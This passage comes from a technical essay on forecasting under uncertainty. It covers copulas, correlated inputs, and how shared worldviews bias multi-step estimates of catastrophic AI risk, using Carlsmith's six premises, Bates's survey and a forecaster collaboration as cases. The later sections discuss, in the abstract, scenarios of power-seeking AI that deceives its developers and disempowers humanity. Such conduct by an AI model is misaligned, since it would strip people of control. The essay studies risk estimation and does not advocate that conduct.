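The last step applies the inverse CDF of the triangular distribution to u = 0.610. Above the 25th percentile, this function is 6 − √(12·(1 − u)). In this draw, effective compute grows about 22.5-fold in a year. If the inputs had been drawn independently, the same random numbers would have given efficiency growth of 3.2× and a total of about 19-fold. Efficiency growth is higher here because it is correlated with compute, which had a high value in this draw. Over many draws, both inputs keep their marginal distributions.

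More inputs only make L larger. Cincotta, Goodwin and Griesbach (2025), in *Generating Full Monte Carlo S-Curves Without External Software*, work through three variables with correlations of 0.5 (first and second), 0.3 (first and third) and 0.4 (second and third). The third correlated normal is

0.3·Z₁ + 0.289·Z₂ + 0.909·Z₃.

The squares of the three weights add up to 1, so the result is still a standard normal. The method can be run in an ordinary spreadsheet with one added function.

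### Converting between correlations

The r in a normal copula is Pearson's correlation between the underlying normals. If the forecaster has a rank correlation, it needs converting first:

r = 2·sin(π·Spearman/6), and r = sin(π·Kendall/2).

| Value entered | r if it is Spearman's | r if it is Kendall's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Forgetting the conversion does little harm with Spearman's correlation but a lot with Kendall's.

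The final inputs keep the rank correlations of the normals because steps 4 and 5 preserve order. Without a further adjustment, they keep the Pearson correlation exactly only when the marginals are normal, although Cincotta and colleagues describe the method as preserving linear correlation. If two lognormal inputs each have a log standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms becomes 0.38 between the inputs themselves. The Pearson correlation between two such inputs cannot go below −0.37, even when one always rises as the other falls and their Spearman correlation is −1. Rank correlations are therefore safer to specify for skewed inputs, which are common in AI forecasting.

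### Reordering existing draws

In 1982 Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover published a method for rearranging draws that already exist. Henke sets out the procedure, which in outline is:

1. Draw N values of each input separately.
2. Give each input a column of N scores, which are standard normal values at evenly spaced percentiles. Shuffle every column except the first.
3. Remove any accidental correlation between the shuffled columns, then apply the Cholesky factor of the target matrix.
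4. Rearrange each input's draws to match the order of its new scores, so that the largest draw goes in the row with the largest score, and so on.

Five draws of the two growth rates are enough to show the rearrangement. The target is again a Spearman correlation of 0.5, and the shuffled scores happen to be uncorrelated already.

| First score | Second score, shuffled | Combined score | Rank | Compute growth | Efficiency growth |
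|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.97 | −0.43 | −0.87 | 1 | 2.9× | 2.5× |
| −0.43 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 4 | 3.5× | 4.1× |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.1× | 3.5× |
| 0.43 | −0.97 | −0.60 | 2 | 4.8× | 3.0× |
| 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 5 | 5.9× | 4.9× |

The rearranged draws have a Spearman's correlation of 0.6, not 0.5. A small sample can produce only a limited number of correlations, and the starting shuffle reduces that number further. With ten draws of two inputs, Henke tried 801 targets between −1 and 1 and got only 45 different correlations. Larger samples came much closer to the target. Repeating the procedure brought Pearson's correlation even closer, but for highly skewed inputs it usually moved Spearman's correlation further from the target. Henke concludes that a single pass is probably more than adequate, given how uncertain the target correlations are.

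The method could use ranks directly, but Vose Software's *Rank order correlation and correlation matrices* reports that Iman and Conover found this gave odd scatter plots, pinched in the middle and fanned out at the ends. Normal scores gave the familiar ellipse. In a large sample, they also make the result close to a normal copula.

Reordering is better when the forecaster has draws but no formula for the marginal distribution, perhaps because another team's model produced them. It also suits Latin hypercube sampling, which takes one value from each of N equally probable slices of a distribution, because reordering keeps exactly those values. A copula is better when the simulation generates draws one at a time, when the forecaster wants to calculate conditional distributions, or when a Gaussian pattern of dependence is wrong. Neither method should replace dependence already in the draws,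 so a forecaster with rows of parameters from a bootstrap should reorder whole rows.

Rank reordering and copulas are similar in speed and accuracy. Cincotta and colleagues compared a normal copula with Crystal Ball's reordering method over 5,000 draws. The copula was generally faster, and which method was more accurate depended on the correlation matrix.

Vose Software suggests using rank correlation only for dependencies that have a small effect on the result. To check the effect, it suggests running the model once with the chosen correlation and once with zero correlation, then modelling the relationship more precisely if the results differ substantially.

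### Impossible correlation matrices

Each correlation in a matrix can look reasonable while the set as a whole is impossible. Suppose that a forecaster enters 0.9 between investment and compute growth and 0.9 between investment and staff growth, but leaves compute and staff at the software's default of zero. Now take compute plus staff minus investment, with each measured in standard deviations. By the variance formula, its variance is

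3 + 2 × (0 − 0.9 − 0.9) = −0.6.

A variance cannot be negative, so no three inputs can have these correlations. If A–B and B–C have correlations r₁ and r₂, the correlation for A–C must lie between

r₁·r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) and r₁·r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

With both at 0.9, the limits are 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62 and 0.81 + 0.19 = 1. For larger matrices, software calculates the eigenvalues, which are the variances of certain combinations of the inputs. A matrix is possible only if no eigenvalue is negative. The forecaster should run this check after converting rank correlations, because the conversion occasionally makes a borderline matrix impossible.

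Modest errors in judgment can produce correlations that cannot all hold at once. When Clemen and Reilly moved the correlations in their airline model up or down by 0.25, 5 of the 81 combinations were impossible.

Many programs repair an impossible matrix by replacing it with the nearest valid one, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared changes to the entries. In the investment example, the repair has the following effect.

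| Pair | Entered | Nearest valid matrix | Change to one entry only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment and compute | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Investment and staff | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Compute and staff | 0 | 0.11 | 0.62 or more |

The automatic repair weakens the two correlations that the forecaster thought about to stay close to a zero that nobody chose. It also places the matrix exactly on the limit, where one combination of the inputs has no variance. In a normal copula, compute and staff growth would then determine investment exactly. Clemen and Reilly warn that even a matrix near the limit can make conditional distributions deceptively narrow.

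It is better to change the entry with the least evidence behind it. Here, raising the correlation between compute and staff to 0.81 would leave both of the carefully chosen values unchanged. The correlation would also be 0.81 if investment were the only link between compute and staff, as in a one-factor model.

Software may also alter a matrix that needs no repair. In the one test by Cincotta and colleagues that used real cost data, Crystal Ball classed the matrix as inconsistent and changed it before drawing samples, while the normal copula matched the original more closely. They describe that matrix as linearly dependent, which would make it borderline but still consistent. Whatever method the software uses, a forecaster should compare the correlations of the simulated inputs with the ones entered.

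### Copulas with the same correlation

As the comparison with SEER showed, two copulas can have the same correlation but differ in how often the inputs are extreme together. Tail dependence measures this for the most extreme values. Upper tail dependence is the limit, as p approaches 100, of the chance that Y exceeds its p-th percentile given that X exceeds its own. Lower tail dependence is the limit, as p approaches 0, of the chance that Y falls below its p-th percentile given that X falls below its own.

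A normal copula has no tail dependence unless the correlation is exactly 1. Even when two inputs are strongly correlated, sufficiently extreme values of one almost never coincide with equally extreme values of the other.

The t copula adds a shared random scale. The simulation draws correlated normals as before, draws W from a chi-square distribution with ν degrees of freedom, and multiplies all the normals in that pass by √(ν/W). It then finds their percentiles with Student's t distribution. When W is small, the multiplier stretches every input away from its centre at once. In the earlier draw, with ν = 4 and W = 1, the multiplier is 2, and the growth rates move from 5.9× and 3.8× to 7.0× and 4.1×. Tail dependence, which is the same at both ends, is

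2·t_(ν+1)(−√((ν + 1)(1 − r)/(1 + r))),

where t_(ν+1) is the cumulative t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With 4 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, it is about 0.25. As ν grows, the t copula approaches the normal copula.

The Clayton and Gumbel copulas treat the two ends differently. Clayton's has tail dependence only for low values and Gumbel's only for high ones:

Clayton: C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ), with lower tail dependence of 2^(−1/θ).

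Gumbel: C(u, v) = exp(−((−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ)^(1/θ)), with upper tail dependence of 2 − 2^(1/θ).

Kendall's correlation is θ/(θ + 2) for the Clayton copula and 1 − 1/θ for the Gumbel. The next table compares four copulas that all have a Kendall's correlation of one third, which corresponds to r = 0.5 in the normal and t copulas. Each figure is the chance that the second input falls in the stated part of its distribution, given that the first falls in the same part of its own.

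| Copula | Lowest 10% | Lowest 1% | Highest 10% | Highest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32% | 13% | 32% | 13% |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 38% | 29% | 38% | 29% |
| Clayton (θ = 1) | 53% | 50% | 18% | 2% |
| Gumbel (θ = 1.5) | 26% | 7% | 46% | 42% |

The normal and t copulas differ only slightly at the 10% level but by more than a factor of two at the 1% level. A forecaster may therefore never notice the difference in an 80% interval but will notice it when estimating a 1-in-100 outcome. Haas (1999), in *On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment*, found that the choice of method for correlating inputs can substantially affect the output. The dependence structure mattered little in the medical examples mentioned earlier. Both findings are plausible because the effect depends on the model and on which part of the output the analyst needs.

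A Clayton copula would suit growth in compute and in algorithms if the forecaster thinks an investment collapse would slow both sharply but expects breakthroughs in each to come separately. To make the link strong between high values instead, the forecaster can reverse the copula by replacing each percentile u with 1 − u, as Vose Software's *Copulas* explains. A reversed Clayton copula would also suit an expert like the one in an earlier example, whose answers imply a correlation of 0.59 but who sees a 60% chance that one input will be in its top tenth if the other is. With the same Kendall's correlation, the reversed copula puts that chance at about 60%, compared with 38% for the normal copula.

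Whether a copula has tail dependence may matter more than its exact family. *The t Copula and Related Copulas* (Demarta and McNeil, 2005) shows that the Clayton and Gumbel copulas are good approximations to two copulas that describe the extremes of the t copula.

A drawback of the t copula in models with many inputs is that its shared scale affects all of them. Even pairs with zero correlation have a tail dependence of about 0.08 with 4 degrees of freedom. Inputs that the forecaster considers unrelated should therefore be left out of the copula.

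A vine copula avoids this by building the joint distribution from pair copulas. For three inputs, the forecaster chooses one copula for A and B, one for B and C, and one for A and C given B. Some pairs can then have tail dependence while others have none. Vines built from normal copulas also cannot produce an impossible correlation matrix. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, B and C also have a correlation of 0.9, and A and C have a correlation of c given B, then the overall correlation between A and C is 0.81 + 0.19·c. This stays within the possible limits for every c from −1 to 1. However, ten inputs need 45 pair copulas, most of them conditional on other inputs, and few experts could judge a correlation that is conditional on several others. Forecasters can simplify a vine by treating the later pairs as conditionally independent.

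AI forecasters will rarely have enough data to choose between copulas. Ten years of forecast errors contain, on average, one year in the lowest tenth for each input. An empirical copula, which resamples the ranks in the data, does not solve this. Vose Software points out that with nine observations, the simplest version of this copula produces nothing outside the 10th to 90th percentiles. In practice, forecasters can use a normal copula for the main forecast, then rerun it with a t copula if very early or very late dates matter.

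### The credit models of 2008

The best-known failure involving a copula comes from finance. In 2000 David Li, a quantitative analyst, proposed using copulas to model when different borrowers would default. Banks and rating agencies came to rely on normal copulas for collateralized debt obligations, securities that pool many loans or bonds and pay investors in order of seniority. The senior layers lose money only if many borrowers default together, so their value is very sensitive to the assumed dependence between defaults. Many top-rated layers suffered large losses in the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

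Felix Salmon, writing in *Wired* in 2009, called Li's work the formula that "killed Wall Street". Critics objected that it lacked tail dependence and that its users described a whole pool with a single correlation. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears disputed this account in 2014, after interviewing people who built and used the models. Many of them knew the normal copula was flawed and did not believe in it. It stayed in use partly because it gave traders a common way to quote prices and fitted the way banks booked profits. Others attribute the losses more to the inputs, which came from years when house prices were rising, and to the incentives to sell and rate the securities.

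A simple calculation shows why a bad copula is hard to distinguish from a bad correlation. Suppose each loan in a very large pool has a 5% chance of default, and a senior layer loses money if more than a fifth of the loans default.

| Copula | Correlation | Chance that over a fifth default |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| Normal | 0.3 | 4.3% |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.1 | 5.4% |

An analyst who used the first row because they underestimated the correlation would have understated the risk more than tenfold, and so would one who overlooked tail dependence. The evidence from 2008 is a strong reason for caution about using a normal copula to calculate the chance that many things go wrong together, such as the chance that several safeguards on an AI system all fail. It does not show that the normal copula is always unsuitable, because a different copula would have helped only if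 its users had also given it realistic default rates and correlations.

### Copulas in an AI risk scenario

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, applies a normal copula to the risks of using AI in a business process. The example is a hypothetical delivery company whose process has three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. Because data on AI failures are scarce, Perrier starts from distributions for comparable processes without AI and adjusts them. For example, warehouse picking with AI takes 8 time units on average instead of 10, but has a 2% chance of drawing from a distribution with a very long tail.

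The simulation adds up the results of the three stages.

| Scenario | Mean total | Chance above 30 | 95th percentile | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13.0 | 17% | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| AI picking only | 10.9 | 11% | 37.8 | 44.8 |
| AI in all three stages | 11.8 | 5% | 30.6 | 63.1 |

With AI in every stage, bad outcomes are less common but the worst ones are more severe. An analyst who looked only at the 95th percentile would see full automation as the safest choice and miss those more severe outcomes.

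Perrier's model is not evidence about real AI systems, because Perrier chose the failure rates and tail shapes. It also does not show how much dependence contributes, because Perrier assumes moderate correlation between forecasting errors and picking times and weaker correlation between picking and delivery, but does not give the values or run the model with independent stages for comparison. The stated distributions are enough to make that comparison for the case without AI. Independent stages would give a 95th percentile of about 39 and a 14% chance of a total above 30, so the correlations widened the result modestly.

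The total adds forecasting errors, in per cent, to picking and delivery times, so an underestimate of demand can cancel a delay in the warehouse. When the stages are independent, the forecasting errors account for about 90% of the variance, so the result depends mainly on a quantity measured in different units from the rest. In the full-AI case, the normal copula gives no tail dependence between stages, so severe outcomes could come entirely from the long tails that Perrier assigned to individual stages. If one fault in a shared AI model could disable all three stages, a t copula or an explicit common failure would represent the risk better.

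Perrier also simulated the process as a Markov chain, in which each stage moves between normal operation, minor failure and major failure with set probabilities. In this version, using AI only for picking raised the average of the worst 5% from 130 to 166, but in the copula version it lowered that average from 50.5 to 44.8. The two versions use different assumptions and scales, so their totals are not comparable, but partial automation improves the worst outcomes in one and worsens them in the other.

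## Handling worldviews in multi-step estimates of AI risk

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk often multiply the probabilities of several steps that must all happen. Because the steps are yes-or-no events, the forecaster can estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, without using a copula to relate them. This is hard in practice because a single worldview, or general outlook on AI, can influence a forecaster's estimates for every step.

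### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the risk into six premises about the period up to 2070. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

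| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
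| This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Carlsmith rounds the product to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios in which one of the premises is false, such as a company deploying a dangerous system by accident. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises.

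Carlsmith calls these numbers unstable. Low-end probabilities for the six premises give a risk estimate of about 1%, high-end ones give about 40%, and the central estimate varies from 1% to 10% with Carlsmith's mood. Drawing the probabilities from ranges narrows the spread a little, but Carlsmith warns that this method misses some correlations.

Those correlations affect the best single estimate as well as the spread. As an illustration with invented weights, suppose there is a 25% chance that all the low-end answers are right, a 25% chance that all the high-end answers are, and a 50% chance that the central ones are. The average risk is then about 13%, more than twice the central estimate.

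### Two worldviews and six steps

The chain rule multiplies the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on all the earlier ones. This is the rule behind a Bayesian network in which every earlier step is a parent of the next, and it is exact however strongly the steps depend on one another. The answer is wrong if the forecaster instead multiplies six unconditional probabilities as though the steps were independent.

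Suppose a forecaster considers two worldviews equally likely. Under the pessimistic one, each of six steps required for catastrophe has a 0.9 chance of happening, given the steps before it. Under the optimistic one, each has a 0.3 chance. Because the same worldview is correct for all six steps, the forecaster's probability of catastrophe is the average of 0.9⁶ (53.1%) and 0.3⁶ (0.07%), which is 26.6%. Averaging the worldviews at each step instead gives 0.6 per step and 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, overall, less than a fifth of the correct figure.

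The multiplication rule also gives 26.6% if the forecaster uses the correct conditional probabilities. Each step is three times as likely under the pessimistic worldview, so each step that happens triples the odds in favour of that worldview. The odds start at 1 to 1 and reach 243 to 1 before the last step.

| Step | Chance that the pessimistic worldview is right, before this step | Probability of this step, given the earlier ones |
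|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 96% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.89 |
| 6 | 99.6% | 0.90 |

To estimate the sixth probability, a forecaster has to imagine that five alarming events have already happened and think almost entirely as a pessimist would. A forecaster who moved only halfway from 0.60 to the correct value at each step would get a combined estimate of 12%, less than half the correct answer.

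### Several separate routes to harm

The error reverses when any one of several events would be enough to cause harm, and assuming independence then overstates the risk. Shared compute similarly lowered the chance that at least one of two routes to advanced AI would succeed. Suppose there are six routes to a catastrophe, each with a 30% chance on the pessimistic worldview and a 2% chance on the optimistic one, for an average of 16%. Treating the routes as independent gives a 1 − 0.84⁶, or 65%, chance that at least one occurs. Calculating it within each worldview gives 88% and 11%, which average to 50%.

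The same reasoning applies if safety requires several steps. If humanity survives only if six things go right, and each has a 0.9 or 0.3 chance depending on which of two equally likely worldviews is correct, then the chance of survival is 26.6%. Treating the steps as independent, each with the average chance of 0.6, would give 4.7%. Accounting for the shared worldview therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe from 95% to 73%, whereas it raises a risk estimate built from steps towards disaster.

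### The dispute over the multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for when someone lists several stages leading to an outcome, multiplies their probabilities and gets a misleadingly small number. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six stages and giving each a 50% chance. By the time Trump had passed four of them, prediction markets put his chance at 74%, while Silver's 50% for each of the two remaining stages would have implied 25%.

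Yudkowsky identifies three causes. First, people condition too weakly on the earlier stages, or not at all, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one. Second, they overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. A forecaster who never gives any step more than 90% will give at most 53% to a chain of six steps and 12% to a chain of twenty.

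The Trump example is weaker evidence than it looks. Traders in the 2016 markets knew how Trump had won the earlier stages and who was still running, while Silver had to allow for every way Trump might have passed them. An event with a 2% chance also happens occasionally. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's staged estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Kaufman replied that he had conditioned each probability on the earlier steps, and that he wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. In the same discussion, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme, recalled that its best forecasters used staged estimates all the time.

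Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the three premises of a shorter version of the argument, for a product of 77%. He thought even this was too low, partly because he had not fully allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because catastrophe could happen in ways that the premises exclude. He also thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right.

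Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He acknowledges that people may treat the premises as less correlated than they are, that adding premises may lower the estimate, and that the conclusion could be true even if some premises are false. He therefore regards his figure as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. But he also points out that an argument with few premises can make it easy to overlook how much has to happen, and that some outcomes do require many steps.

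As a check, Carlsmith also answered the three-premise version. His answers of 65%, 35% and 20% again give about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because he was trying to be consistent and had become used to thinking in terms of six. But the number of premises cannot explain his disagreement with Soares, since in the three-premise version Carlsmith puts the risk at 7% and Soares at 90% if APS systems are possible by 2070. Soares attributes the gap to substantive disagreements, for example about how suddenly AI will become dangerous.

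People can also make the opposite error and judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, which is called the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that most participants in an experiment thought a woman with a history of activism was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A vivid account of AI deceiving its makers and taking power might seem likely for the same reason, and listing the steps makes the forecaster question each one. Carlsmith felt some of this doubt about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go". However, Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that readers who know about the conjunction fallacy may find a misleading chain of stages more persuasive.

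Reluctance to give extreme probabilities can also raise the final estimate. If a step deserves a probability of 0.1% and a cautious forecaster gives it 5%, the final estimate is fifty times too high. Staged estimates are biased downwards only when most of the steps are more likely than forecasters are willing to say.

There is little direct evidence on which error is larger. One of Carlsmith's reviewers gave probabilities for six steps that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%, as critics of staged estimates would expect. But in a survey of 42 people, direct estimates of the overall risk roughly matched the product of the respondents' answers to the separate steps. They answered both kinds of question together, so they may have adjusted their answers to agree.

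### Mixing answers from different people

Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, one of the most optimistic analyses of Carlsmith's argument, was based on that survey. Bates recruited the 42 respondents in 2022 from three online communities interested in AI risk, and 14 of them described themselves as experts to some degree. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, except that they took the invention of advanced AI as given, dropped the 2070 deadline, and separated AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe.

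Bates then applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why nobody has detected alien civilisations. For each of 5,000 results, the method drew one answer to each question at random, regardless of who had given it, and multiplied the answers together. One result might combine an optimist's view of whether alignment is hard with a pessimist's view of whether humans could contain a hostile AI. (Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.)

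Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. The arithmetic mean was 9.7%. Bates's headline figure was the geometric mean of the odds, 1.6%, which is calculated by converting each probability to odds, averaging the logarithms of the odds, and converting the result back to a probability. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

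Bates's central point, that one very low answer makes the whole product low, is correct. A high answer elsewhere cannot compensate because no probability exceeds 1. A single average therefore does not show how wide and lopsided the range of opinion is. But the size of the headline figure also depends on mixing the answers and on the choice of average.

The two-worldview example separates these effects. Suppose half the respondents answer 0.9 to all six questions and the other half answer 0.3.

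| Statistic | Answers mixed across people | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.7% | 26.6% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Share of results below 3% | 66% | 50% |
| Share of results above 50% | 1.6% | 50% |

Mixing nearly eliminates the high results, because a high product requires six pessimistic answers in a row. But the geometric mean hardly changes, because a product is a sum on a logarithmic scale, and dependence does not change the mean of a sum. A forecaster who looks only at the geometric mean will therefore not notice that mixing has removed the dependence.

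Bates's survey shows the same pattern. When readers of the essay objected to mixing different respondents' answers, Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers together instead. The arithmetic mean rose from 9.7% to 17.3%, while the geometric mean of the odds rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Some respondents had skipped questions, which may account for part of the difference. Bates had called the original method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" in the essay, but considered an error of this size tolerable when opinions ranged over orders of magnitude.

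The choice of average matters even more. If exactly one of several worldviews is right, and the forecaster does not know which, the probability to use in a decision is the arithmetic mean of their risk estimates, weighted by how likely each worldview is. In Bates's results, the risk had a 7.6% chance of being above 35%. These cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, so the total cannot be as low as 1.6%.

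The geometric mean of the odds has performed well in tests on large sets of forecasts, where people often interpret similar evidence with different amounts of error. It is less suitable for combining models that contradict each other, such as a worldview in which alignment is easy and one in which it is nearly impossible.

The headline estimate of 1.6% also depended on a small number of very low answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. Bates acknowledged that almost every respondent had put the overall risk above 1.6%. That makes the estimate a poor summary of what the respondents believe, although they could all be wrong.

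### Keeping each person's answers together

A forecaster can avoid mixing answers from people with different worldviews by resampling whole respondents, just as a bootstrap resamples whole rows of data. Each pass of the simulation picks one respondent at random and uses all of that person's answers. If an answer is missing, the forecaster should leave that person out or estimate the answer from people with similar views, instead of drawing it from the whole group. The forecaster then reports the arithmetic mean and spread of the results.

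When the estimate is just a product of probabilities, its mean is the average of the respondents' own products, so no simulation is necessary. Resampling is useful when the steps are part of a larger model, such as one that also estimates how much a safety policy would reduce the fourth probability in each case.

Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave a probability for every premise, and the products of their answers range from 0.00002% to 44%. Averaging the answers to each premise and then multiplying gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's answers and then averaging the products gives 11.2%, twice as much. One very pessimistic reviewer accounts for a large part of the 11.2%, but without that reviewer the two figures are 4.0% and 7.1%, so the second is still about 1.8 times the first.

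The next table shows where the difference comes from. In the last column, each reviewer's weight is the probability they gave to all the earlier premises being true together. If those premises turned out to be true, the reviewers who had expected them would deserve more trust on the next one.

| Premise | Simple average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible | 62% | 62% |
| Strong incentives | 67% | 64% |
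| Alignment is much harder | 52% | 62% |
| High-impact failures | 58% | 66% |
| Humanity loses power | 53% | 74% |
| Existential catastrophe | 84% | 94% |
| Product | 5.6% | 11.2% |

Most of the increase comes from the third and fifth premises. Reviewers who thought alignment would be hard also tended to think that failures would grow until humanity lost power, and the correlation between those two answers is 0.91. With nine reviewers, the 95% interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.98, and 0.91 is probably too high because it is the strongest of 15 correlations. The second premise slightly offsets the increase because reviewers who expected APS systems to be possible were not more likely to expect strong incentives to build them, so differences in general optimism do not explain all the answers.

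Keeping each respondent's answers together is not always better. If one respondent is an expert on chips and another on computer security, their answers may differ because each knows more about one step. In that case, it makes sense to combine the best-informed answer to each step. Mixing answers at random does not do this, because it uses the security expert's view of chips as often as the chip expert's.

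Resampling whole people also keeps any mistakes they share. If respondents failed to condition on the earlier steps, each person's product will be too low, and so will the average. The choice of respondents may matter more than anything the analyst does with their answers. Carlsmith notes that the people he discusses these issues with are heavily selected for being concerned about them. In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Rohin Shah filled in the premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. Two researchers from the same field can agree this closely because they have read the same arguments, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between people with unrelated backgrounds.

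### Whether alignment comes before catastrophe

Bates later used the same survey to question a different assumption. Carlsmith's premises do not include the timing of each step, so multiplying their probabilities leaves out the possibility that researchers will solve alignment after dangerous AI exists but before it causes a catastrophe. In Bates's second model, the result depends on which of three events happens first: an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as nuclear war.

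The respondents' median dates were 2054 to 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for alignment. In a model that used only the medians, alignment would always come slightly too late. But the respondents disagreed widely, and about a fifth of them expected alignment first. With the full range of dates, the estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Part of this reduction came from unrelated disasters happening first, not from greater safety. Moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because it allowed more time to solve alignment.

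The second model showed the effect of timing clearly, but it again ignored correlations between respondents' answers. It fixed the probability of each step at its average and drew the dates at random from the survey. Respondents who expect fast AI progress may expect both catastrophe and alignment to come early. Suppose the mean date is 2055 for catastrophe and 2060 for alignment, each with a standard deviation of 15 years. The chance that alignment comes first is 41% if the dates are independent but 30% if their correlation is 0.8, because correlated dates reverse their average order less often.

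The probabilities and the dates are probably related as well. Suppose pessimists put the risk at 20% and see a 10% chance that alignment will be solved in time to prevent a catastrophe, while optimists put the risk at 2% and that chance at 60%. With equal numbers of each, the average risk before allowing for a solution is 11%. Multiplying this by the average chance that no solution arrives in time, 65%, reduces it to 7.2%. Calculating each group's risk separately and then averaging reduces it only to 9.4%, because the optimists, who think a timely solution is more likely, already put the risk low. Bates's reduction of about a third could therefore be too large, but checking this would require reanalysing the survey person by person.

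### How far views on AI risk cluster

The clearest evidence of separate worldviews comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a study that brought together two opposing groups. Some of the 22 participants were experts on AI risk, and others were generalist forecasters with strong records. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, while the sceptical group's was 0.12%.

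The participants spent weeks discussing their reasons and looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither group moved much towards the other. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. If each disagreement were about a separate fact, learning a few of those facts should narrow the gap more. The result fits better with each group having a general outlook that affects how its members interpret new facts.

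A rough calculation shows how much the method of averaging could matter in a staged estimate. Suppose each group had spread its overall estimate evenly over six conditional steps. The concerned group would give each step 76% and the sceptical group 33%. Averaging the two groups' answers at each step and multiplying the results gives 2.6%, while averaging their overall estimates gives 10.1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the study cannot measure what share of forecasters belong to each camp or hold views in between. The average depends heavily on these shares. Giving the concerned group a weight of 20% instead of 50% would lower it from 10.1% to 4.1%. The groups were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.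 Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how suddenly AI would become dangerous, which a label such as "optimist" would describe poorly.

Professional background is an unreliable guide to worldview. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. An analyst who grouped respondents by job title and then mixed different people's answers within each group could still lose most of the dependence among inputs.

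Forecasters disagree much less on some questions. The institute's chief executive has since said that generalist forecasters and domain experts have so far been fairly close on how AI affects the risks of biological and cyber attacks. A model that combines such questions with ones about AI taking power should therefore estimate the dependence between each pair of answers separately, since a single factor for general pessimism would link some of them too strongly.

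## Checking compute-based timeline and takeoff models

Compute-based models estimate how much compute an advanced AI system would need and how fast the supply will grow. The best-known early example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) extended it into a model of takeoff, and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connected AI development to the wider economy. Other models examine whether AI research could keep speeding itself up through better software alone, producing a "software intelligence explosion". They include a 2025 model by Davidson and Houlden and two from October 2026, one by Tadepalli and the other by Li, Gao and colleagues in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*.

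A reader can check each of these models by listing the inputs that vary from draw to draw, the equations that connect them, and any correlations the modeller entered. Inputs not linked by an equation or a correlation are independent by default.

| Model | Uncertain inputs | Links in the equations | Correlations entered |
|---|---|---|---|
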